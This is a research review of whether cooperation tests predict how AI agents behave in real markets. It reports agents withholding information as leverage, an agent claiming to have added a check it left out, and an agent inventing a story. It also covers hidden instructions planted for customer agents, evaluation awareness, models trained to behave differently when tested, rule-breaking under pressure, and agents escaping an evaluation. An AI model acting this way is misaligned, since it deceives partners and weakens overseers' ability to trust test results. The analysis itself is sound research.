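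Khatua and colleagues call this the curse of coordination. The name is a little strong, since part of the gap arises because agents in a pair, unlike a lone agent, cannot see all the changes being made. Still, the comparison shows that being able to do a task does not guarantee being able to share it with another agent. A solo coding benchmark would have overestimated these pairs' performance by a factor of two.

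The gap between solo and paired success can't serve as a cooperation score by itself. The weakest model tested, Qwen3-30B, had almost no gap because it did badly in both settings. A tester would need to report both success rates.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but cutting off messages made no significant difference to how often pairs succeeded. Messages did reduce clashing edits. When an agent opened with a plan, 29% of runs ended in a clash, compared with 52% of the other runs. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Kumar and colleagues also found no reliable link between a model's play in the games and how much cooperative language its teams used.

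Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had told them, 32% to agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication. In one broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The agent had nothing to gain, and this looks like a mistake. For a partner relying on the check, the damage is the same as if the agent had lied. A certificate based on the share of promises kept would count mistakes and lies alike. That may be right for the supplier, but the certificate would not show whether a better model or a better incentive is needed.

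### Free help that agents withheld

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate the two causes. They built a simulated company in which ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Every agent always has two tasks open, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. In each of 20 rounds, agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Agents aren't penalized for sending a piece, and they keep their own copy. The prompt tells all agents to cooperate and to maximize the whole system's revenue.

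This setup poses no dilemma. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes 204 tasks, and Yadav and colleagues used that total as a ceiling against which to compare eight models. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents that don't send what others ask for. When software answers every request, any shortfall should come from agents that fail to ask or to submit. The table shows the results for six of the models as a percentage of the ceiling.

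| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini look like similarly mediocre teammates in normal play, but the other two columns suggest they have opposite faults. Flash sends what other agents ask for but is bad at getting what it needs, while GPT-5-mini is very good at the work but poor at helping the others.

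OpenAI's o3 evidently understood the job, since it completed almost every possible task when the software guaranteed that it would get answers. In normal play, it answered about 60% of requests, and 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting contained language about withholding or leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3's output nearly tripled.

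The method separates the two faults less cleanly for o3-mini. Automating its requests should have made its job easier, yet its output fell by two thirds. In normal play it had answered about 95% of requests, and its notes barely mentioned withholding. With requests automated, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had the information to finish, down from 95%. An agent that was unwilling to help others would have no reason to hold back its own tasks. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, in which case the second column measures the ability to handle many requests as well as the willingness to help. GPT-5-mini's submissions also fell, though by less, and its output rose more when the prompt spelled out what to do (99%) than when sharing earned a bonus (75%).

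Yadav and colleagues also report that capability does not predict cooperation, based on a correlation of 0.16 between the models' general ratings and their output. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so they could have missed a fairly strong link. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can be a worse teammate, but not that capability is irrelevant. All of these models have since had successors.

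### Teammates and trading partners

In all three studies, the agents that worked together ran the same model and had compatible goals. No agent worked for a principal who would profit from another agent's loss. The studies therefore measured teamwork, but the supplier wants to know how agents behave towards rivals.

The difference between the two settings could even reverse the agents' ranking. In the simulated company, where o3 and its colleagues shared one revenue figure, treating information as a bargaining chip was disastrous. But a purchasing agent that treated the factory's maximum price that way would be doing its job. An agent that sends all its information to whoever asks would rank first in the simulated company and be hopeless in a negotiation. We also can't tell from either result whether the agent would keep a promise to a supplier once a cheaper offer arrives.

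A study that answered the supplier would keep Kumar's design but measure a different outcome. It would give a large set of models the games, a solo version of a working task, and a two-agent version in which the agents trade over several months and can gain by breaking promises. The two agents would have different principals and, ideally, be different models. The game scores would have to improve on a forecast made from the solo results, for models that were not used to fit the forecast.

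## What have agents done in open deployments, and can it be compared with test scores?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers chose both the agent and everyone it dealt with. The factory's purchasing agent will work in open deployment, where it will deal with counterparties its developer neither chose nor controls. Public records of agents in open deployments, available since early 2026, show a lot of spam and little mutual help, but not whether the same agents would have done well on a test.

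Deployments can be more or less open. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies them by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents to a shared setting with agreed rules. An open environment has no central authority. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also considers how "permeable" an agent market is, meaning how much the market and the human economy can affect each other.

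The table applies both ideas to four cases. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents order meals and hire contractors. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, and ERC-8004 is a standard for public registers where anyone can list an agent or rate one.

| Case | Who could take part | Governance | Effects outside |
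|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Agents the researchers set up | Singular | None, since the customers and goods are invented |
| Project Deal | Agents of 69 Anthropic employees | Singular | Real goods changed hands |
| Moltbook | Almost any agent | One company runs the site, and many owners run the agents | Some, including cryptocurrency speculation |
| ERC-8004 | Any agent | Open | Some agents take payments |

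Only Moltbook and ERC-8004 count as open deployments. The other two are still useful because the researchers knew exactly which models were running.

### Trading snowboards and ping-pong balls

For Project Deal, Claude interviewed Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers on the company's Slack, haggled in plain English and closed deals without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one. In that copy, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

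In two of the copies, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic compared the prices of items that sold in more than one copy. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price of an item was $12.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their loss. On a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. A record based on complaints or ratings would therefore not show this kind of loss.

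Driving a harder bargain isn't necessarily uncooperative. But while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent made up a story about moving into a new home. The story was harmless, but a similar invention about a bicycle's condition would mislead a buyer.

The agents in Project Deal had little opportunity to break a promise, because their owners were responsible for delivering once the agents closed a deal. All the agents were Claude models working for colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The 186 deals are good evidence that agents can reach agreements, but they provide little evidence about whether agents keep them when a better offer comes along.

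### Slow restaurants and false advertising

Magentic Marketplace had more difficult counterparties. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers searched 300 businesses for suitable ones. A customer's gain was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of getting everything requested, *F* is 1 if the order includes everything and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. A customer who values a meal with parking at $20 and pays $10 gains $10, but loses $10 if there is no parking. Bansal and colleagues' main measure was the sum of all customers' gains, so it leaves out what the other side earns, as the focal scores in earlier contests do.

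Some agents came close to the best possible total gain for customers when the software gave them the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, the total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives would be easy to trade with but also easy to exploit. All the models tended to do this, so replying quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer did.

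Bansal and colleagues also had some restaurants claim fake awards, make up customer reviews, spread false stories of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their own descriptions. Cooperation games rarely include such tactics, but a purchasing agent on the open internet will probably encounter them.

### A forum where few agents answer

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, works much like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. A human owner sets up each agent, which typically runs every few hours to read and write. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts up to 31 July. Their paper, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compares these with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own communities.

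By their counts, 75% of the Moltbook accounts never left a comment, compared with 59% on early Reddit. On Moltbook, an agent often commented on two others and got no response from either. Accounts answered each other more often on Reddit. Few Moltbook accounts stayed active for three months.

Nobody on a forum is obliged to reply, though, so an unanswered comment doesn't break an agreement. *Molt Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to measuring cooperation. It identified 164 events in which several agents worked on a task together, and 11 of these events (6.7%) were successful. The groups did significantly worse than comparable agents working alone, which fits what CooperBench found for pairs of coding agents.

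*Governance by Design* (2026) interprets the 6.7% as coordination that is statistically detectable but not robust, and proposes 25% as the rate at which coordination would be strong enough to support institutions. The 6.7% figure narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so even "detectable" slightly overstates the result.

Averages over the whole site can also be misleading. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in a two-week dataset. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. An average over comments would therefore have depended heavily on the platform's spam controls.

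### Reputations for less than a cent

An agent could judge whether a stranger is trustworthy by looking up the stranger's past dealings. The ERC-8004 standard is meant to make this possible on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. It has one register for agents' identities, one for ratings by their clients and one for independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the identity and ratings registers on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

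| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

So most of the "agents" were placeholders, and a few people probably controlled most of the reviewer accounts. Submitting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and well under a cent on the other two blockchains.

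Even honest ratings would be hard to average. Under the same label, some reviewers scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and hundreds of entries gave an agent's revenue instead of a rating. The standard permits almost any number, so a single reviewer can set an agent's average at will. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

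The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect other services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. The register for independent checks, which comes closest to holding certificates, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

### What a field record would have to contain

To compare conduct in the field with a test score, we would need a rate:

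promises kept ÷ chances to break one.

In a laboratory game such as GovSim, the software fixes the number of chances to cooperate. There is no agreed way to count those chances in open deployments. A purchasing agent that kept 50 promises may have turned down 50 better offers to do so, or may never have received one. An agent that sensibly refused a bad deal may leave no record of the refusal. On Moltbook, one could count replies, joint tasks or warnings about scams, and each count would probably produce a different ranking of the agents.

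We would also need to know which configuration produced the behaviour. Di Ciocco and colleagues say they generally don't know which models, prompts, memory and tools are behind Moltbook accounts. *Molt Dynamics* describes a mix of Claude, GPT and open-source models. An owner can change the model without changing the account's name, so an account's long history may belong to several agents.

Some posts attributed to agents may have been written by humans. A security flaw in Moltbook's early weeks let humans post as any agent. Li tried to detect human steering from timing, on the theory that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced.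 The rest were unclear.

This method can wrongly classify an agent as human-influenced because of a technical outage. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the period. If an agent posted exactly every four hours but one of its 70 gaps between posts was that outage, it would score about 1.04 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation excluded the outage. Li did find that accounts with irregular timing were the first to return afterward, as expected if people were operating them. Still, the 54.8% is best treated as a rough estimate.

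The most informative records are usually private. Xiong and colleagues could see ratings and some payments, but hardly any of the work that agents did for clients, because it happened off the blockchain. July's Hugging Face attack is an exception. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) found it documented well enough to model mathematically. But those agents had escaped from an evaluation, and agents' ordinary business is rarely investigated so closely.

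### Five differences between test and field

Even if researchers could get good records, an agent might behave differently in the field than in tests for at least five reasons. Researchers have tested some of these reasons much more thoroughly than others.

- **Changing partners.** This is the best-tested difference, and the mix of partners affected the results in Melting Pot, in the Concordia contest and in the studies of fishing and pricing. Many studies still pair a model with itself, including *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tested six models in two-player games and leaves mixed pairs and repeated play to future work.
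- **Real stakes.** Researchers have mostly simulated these. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents work to earn the energy that keeps them running. They hardly ever donated energy when told to compete but did so often when told to cooperate, and some gave away so much that they shut down. Project Deal involved real goods, but Anthropic varied the model, not the stakes.
- **Adversaries.** GovSim tested a greedy newcomer, and Magentic Marketplace tested false advertising and hidden instructions. Real adversaries can also study a particular agent for weeks and adapt to its weaknesses, which a fixed list of tricks doesn't capture.
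- **Long histories.** There is evidence that memory matters. When the researchers removed agents' memory in *The Energy Society*, the agents took on far more of the hard jobs, apparently because they could no longer learn from earlier failures. But simulated histories are short compared with years of trade between two firms, and the field can't fill the gap yet because most Moltbook accounts are short-lived.
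- **Unclear ends.** Repeated games have varied the chance that each round is the last, but they usually tell the players what it is. A supplier doesn't know when the factory will drop it, and the purchasing agent may not know either.

These differences may also affect one another. For instance, a bad reputation does little harm to an agent that can open a new account, so a long history may encourage honesty only where identities are hard to replace. Testing each difference separately would not reveal these interactions.

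Stakes may help explain why studies of Moltbook disagree about how social its agents are. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests the studies describe different parts of the same population. Most of the forum's agents had no shared task and nothing to lose by ignoring one another, so we can't infer from their silence how they would treat a regular trading partner.

### How to find out whether a test predicts conduct

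Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, have come closest to the study that is needed. They ran 13 agents of their own on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and recorded every agent's model, instructions and rules. An agent told to explain things averaged 261 words per message, while one told to speak rarely averaged 9. Changing the model also affected message length, with GPT 5.4 averaging 96 words and Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 216.

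Wilson and colleagues therefore knew exactly what they had deployed, and their agents interacted with strangers the researchers hadn't chosen. But they measured length, style and choice of topic, not whether agents helped anyone or kept an agreement. They also ran only one agent per configuration, so some of the differences between configurations may come from what each agent happened to encounter. And they didn't give the agents a cooperation test beforehand, so there are no scores to compare with the agents' behavior in deployment.

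A validation study would add these missing parts.

1. Researchers fix a set of configurations, including some they expect to do badly, so that, unlike the driving-test study, they also have data on those that fail.
2. They score every configuration on the cooperation test, run the test again to measure its reliability, and give each configuration a solo version of the work to measure its ability. They lock the scores away before deployment.
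3. They put several copies of each configuration into a market with outside counterparties who have agreed to take part, and assign trading partners at random as far as possible. A spending limit and a compensation fund protect those who meet the bad agents.
4. The market leaves a few days between each deal and its delivery, so that better offers can arrive. Each time an agent could profit by backing out, that counts as one chance. Assessors who don't know the test scores record whether the agent kept its word, and note separately any failure that looks like a mistake.
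5. The researchers measure how much the test scores add to a forecast of promise-keeping based on ability, using configurations they held back.

The number of configurations depends on how strongly the test and the field are related, and on how much noise there is in each. Noise weakens the correlation that a study observes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the field record).

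For an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 3 + (2.8/artanh *r*)² configurations, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8, agents break 10% of their promises on average, and the true rates of different configurations have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured them. Under these assumptions, the field record would have a reliability of about 0.5 if each configuration had 36 chances to break a promise, and about 0.8 if it had 144.

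| True correlation | Chances per configuration | Observed correlation | Configurations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 144 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.32 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 144 | 0.24 | 134 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 0.19 | 216 |

Thirteen configurations would be far too few to detect a correlation reliably. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting one only if the observed correlation is at least 0.71. With 36 opportunities per configuration, even a perfect test of conduct would show a correlation of only about 0.63.

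The lower rows of the table are probably more realistic, because ability likely accounts for part of any link between test scores and conduct. The configurations also need to differ substantially, because many results from a few models, as in Kumar's study, would provide much less evidence than the same number of results from many different models.

The study could also examine why agents cooperate, as Perrault and Wilder argue researchers should. The test could score each configuration once when its choices are public and once when they are private. In the market, only some counterparties would be able to publish a rating. If the test measures concern for reputation, the configurations that cooperated only when their choices were public should break more promises to the counterparties who can't rate them.

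Running enough trades may not be difficult. With 77 configurations, each given 36 chances to profit by backing out of a deal, the study needs about 2,800 chances. One copy of Project Deal's market produced 186 deals in a week, which would give 372 chances if both sides of every deal could profit by backing out. Eight such markets would then be enough, or perhaps 40 if only one side in five could. It would be harder to find 77 configurations that differ enough from one another, and outside companies willing to trade with the ones that scored badly.

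## Can an agent behave cooperatively only because it is being tested?

Most cooperation tests have no follow-up in a real market, so nobody would notice if an agent kept its promises only in the test. A good score may be misleading because the model recognized the test, knew the classic games from its training text, or was trained by its developer towards the score. Each problem needs its own remedy. A model may still have memorized the game used in a disguised test, and an agent that can tell a simulated order from a real one can still recognize a test that uses a new game.

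### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Recognition alone doesn't inflate a score. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a share *a* of its promises when it suspects a test and a share *b* when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *t* of test cases and a share *f* of real ones, its test score exceeds its real rate by

(*t* − *f*) × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 80% of test cases and 20% of real ones, and keeps 98% of its promises when suspicious and 88% otherwise. It then keeps 96% of its promises in the test and 90% in real use, so it breaks two and a half times as many as the test suggests. This gap would disappear if the agent were equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion didn't change how often it kept its promises. Researchers have often measured whether agents recognize tests, but have rarely measured how this affects cooperation.

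One way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a difference in open-weight models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Developers' system cards, which report the tests done on a new model, usually count how often the model remarks, unprompted, on being tested. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such remarks in models playing cooperation games, and counted only those where the model also adapted to the test.

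AUROC in the table is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Study | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 12, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Direct questions | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Heidari and colleagues | 6 open-weight | Internal activations | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |
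| Heidari and colleagues | The same 6 | Unprompted remarks | 0.2% to 6.1% of outputs |
| Cobben and colleagues | 10 | Unprompted remarks, with adaptation | 9 of 2,666 records |
| Perrault and Wilder | GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all told they were in an evaluation | Unprompted remarks | 46%, 29% and almost none |

A low rate of remarks about being tested doesn't show that models are unaware of the test. The models in the last row had just read that they were in an evaluation, and most of their answers still didn't mention it. Direct questions can overstate awareness, because an agent in the middle of a job may never consider whether the job is real. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked about transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the purpose was to measure a model, but it usually answered that the transcripts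 came from a benchmark.

Newer models seem to be better at recognizing tests. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model that Li and colleagues tested did this best. They also cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the model's remarks about testing rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Anthropic describes the rate for the later Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in prior models, and reports in its card for Mythos 5 that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. However, the measures can disagree. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two of them pointed in opposite directions for that model.

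Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. An auditor of cooperativeness might have to decline for the same reason.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does, even for safety behaviour in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of testing. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when tempted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two studies that edited remarks about testing in models' written reasoning. In one, the edits changed how often models acted covertly, while in the other they had at most a small effect on open-weight models'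 answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined only one model's behaviour in depth.

The closest evidence on cooperation comes from Perrault and Wilder's simulated world of credits. In one version, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated over many repeated runs and that success was measured by the average number of credits a model earned. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less willing to share. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for copies of itself above credits for other models.

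Two of the three models became less cooperative when told they were being tested. But the same prompt also gave them the scoring rule, which alone could explain the change, since the models may have done what the test appeared to reward. If so, they would probably keep more promises in a test that visibly counted kept promises. A cleaner experiment would tell half the agents that a trade is a test and the other half that it is real, with otherwise identical instructions, and compare how many promises each half keeps.

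### The same payoffs in a different story

Familiarity is harder to isolate, but researchers can keep a game's payoffs and change the story around them. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) did this with three models and five stories, including a business meeting and a conversation between friends. The table gives the cooperation rates for those two stories in two of the study's four games, with 300 runs behind each rate. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues read these rates off the 2023 paper's charts for *Same Game, Different Story* (2026).

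| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Stag Hunt, business | Stag Hunt, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 17% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 82% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 57% | 100% |

GPT-4 went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating, although its payoffs stayed the same. GPT-3.5 was more consistent, but only because it mostly defected in both stories. A standard that rewarded only consistency would therefore favour the least cooperative of the three models.

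These models are long out of date, but newer ones also behave differently depending on how the game is presented. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on stories about AI risks, such as two defence ministers who must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the 490 stories built on the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model cooperated 47% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time.

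Adding the numbers to the story lowered the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both sides do worst if neither gives way. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed. Two testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one used a table of payoffs and the other used a story.

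The framing results are strong evidence that one version of a game can't represent the others, but only weak evidence that models recite a memorized textbook answer. *Framing the Game* (2025) points out that a payoff matrix signals to a model that it is playing a game, so presenting a bare matrix may also make a test easier to recognize. Wording affects people too. In a classic experiment cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it had a community label or a market label. And a story about weapons introduces possible victims who don't appear in the payoffs, which gives an agent a reasonable motive to hold back.

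*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes how an agent can look cooperative by repeating a number suggested by the prompt. A prompt that gives a group target and a number of rounds suggests an equal split, which in Kumar and colleagues' collective-risk game is one token per player per round. An agent that contributes this amount looks cooperative whether or not it has considered the consequences. A tester can find out whether it has by varying the risk. If missing the target has no penalty, giving tokens is a waste, and an agent that still contributes its share is following a habit.

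### Training towards the score

A developer could also train a model on scenarios like those in the test. This isn't necessarily bad, because an agent that has practised keeping promises in thousands of varied deals may well keep them in real ones. But the score is misleading if the training produces behaviour that appears only in the test.

A model can be trained to behave differently when it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to computer code during evaluations but not in deployment. The review also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. There seems to be no comparable experiment with promises, nor any public case of a developer training a model towards a cooperation score. The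 evidence is therefore weaker here than for recognition or framing, though a certificate that helped to sell agents would give developers a motive to train for the score.

An auditor could compare an agent's score on published scenarios with its score on new ones of the same difficulty. A large gap wouldn't show whether the developer trained on the published scenarios deliberately or included them by accident with other text from the internet, but the score on the new scenarios is the better guide in both cases.

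### Do the parts of cooperation add up?

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that testing agents on more prisoner's dilemmas will teach researchers little. More complex games would not solve the problem, because they make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Today's agents also react to irrelevant wording and pursue goals poorly, so a "defection" may not reflect any strategy. These simulations look so unlike agents' current work that models may easily recognize them as tests.

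The Foundation therefore proposes to measure the capabilities and propensities that make up cooperation. Some of the work would establish how each property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents, and some would measure how much of it a particular agent has. Tilli lists 27 properties in five groups: motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. A tester could study one property, such as keeping commitments even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, through many small tasks with different wording. Averaging the results would remove much of the framing effect, and Tilli expects that at least some of the tasks would be hard to recognize as tests.

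But the supplier needs to know how the whole agent will behave, and nobody has yet shown that the parts predict this. Tilli's example of a property that improves outcomes is universalization reasoning in GovSim, but Silverio and colleagues later attributed most of that improvement to the number in the hint. When Kumar and colleagues compared six game scores with the same reports, the relationships also differed in direction.

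Even if each property is measured accurately, combining the measurements could give a misleading result. The purchasing agent keeps a promise only if it understands it, remembers it and chooses to honour it. If it independently does each of these 95% of the time, it keeps only 86% of its promises. The properties may also interact. An agent that is better at predicting the supplier's reaction might keep more promises when the supplier can retaliate and fewer when it can't. With 27 properties, there are 351 pairs that could interact in ways like this.

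Tilli admits that a neglected or badly defined property might make earlier analysis obsolete, and suggests confirming predictions in simulated scenarios. This would test the proposal fairly, and a validation study in a real market could include such a test by using the measured properties to predict which agents will keep their promises. If a single test of promise-keeping predicted this equally well, measuring 27 properties would not be worthwhile, at least for a certificate.

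### Changing the scenarios, the setting or the source

Other remedies keep whole scenarios but make them harder to memorize or recognize. Held-out scenarios, like those in the Concordia contest, are no longer a surprise once published. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating scenarios as the test runs. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper's test, MAC-Bench, appeared in June 2026 and works in four steps.

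1. A language model turns laws, security standards and company policies into rules that a tester can check, 847 in all.
2. Another model writes a task in which breaking a rule helps the agent succeed, and adds pressure, such as an urgent order from a supposed chief executive.
3. A third model builds a mock workplace with databases, files and servers, and fills it with invented data.
4. The agent does the task, and an automated auditor checks the full record of its actions against the rules.

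Twelve models completed 82% to 98% of their tasks under combined pressure from authority and urgency, but their compliance, weighted by the seriousness of each rule, was only 18% to 52%. Six of the models also took the test without pressure, and their compliance was then 94% to 99%, so that test alone would have passed all six.

MAC-Bench measures obedience to rules, not cooperation, but a tester could use the same method to generate promises and tempting offers. The main drawback would be that agents tested in different months would face different scenarios, so the tester would have to show that these were equally hard before comparing results. Changing the details also doesn't help much if the underlying pattern stays the same, because a developer can train an agent on the rules instead of the scenarios. Zhao and colleagues don't compare generated scenarios with published ones in their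 main experiments, so it is unclear how much memorization their method prevents.

Realistic settings more directly address the problem of agents recognizing tests, but realism is hard to achieve. On a subset of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study, three leading models gave answers that indicated a test more than 83% of the time, on average. A convincing market needs real goods, money and trading partners, and mistakes in it do real damage.

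A tester can also start from records of real use. Li and colleagues examined one method, in which the tester deletes the model's last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write another. They found that traces of the original model remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages, and that these traces affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. Tests of cooperation have a further problem, because the supplier in a recorded negotiation was answering the old agent, and the record can't show how it would have reacted to the new one. The tester would presumably also need permission from both companies to read their negotiations.

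Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's activations to keep it from recognizing that it was being tested, but outside auditors of a closed model usually lack the access to do this. Altering activations can also disrupt the model's output. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings.

By the formula above, the gap also closes if the agent suspects a test as often in real business as in the test. To raise that suspicion, auditors could occasionally pose as ordinary suppliers and announce that they do so. GPT-5.6 Sol shared more when its choices were public, so the chance of an audit might improve some agents' conduct towards every supplier. This would not work on an agent that had learned to tell auditors from real suppliers.

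## Does a result survive a model update?

Suppose the purchasing agent passes a good test that it could not recognize as a test, and a month later the developer replaces the model behind it. The factory's instructions, tools and spending limits stay the same, but the supplier now deals with an agent that nobody has tested. How much this matters depends on how far cooperative behaviour shifts between versions, and in one large experiment it usually shifted a lot.

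### Ten updates in one experiment

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models play 38 classic games in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and most games last ten rounds. The models read the rules in plain words, knew the number of rounds, and chose between two options labeled with neutral letters. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth, so a buyer could not have guessed these rates from tests of ability.

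The table follows models of the same size class from one version to the next.

| Successive models | Average cooperation | Cooperation just after the partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% → 38.5% → 6.3% | 67.2% → 62.9% → 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano → GPT-5 Nano | 15.1% → 1.5% | 35.0% → 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.3 → GPT-5.4 | 53.7% → 23.0% → 48.4% | 72.2% → 34.0% → 64.8% |
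| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% → 56.8% | 12.5% → 54.0% → 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 56.2% → 35.7% | 77.5% → 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 69.0% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 91.7% |
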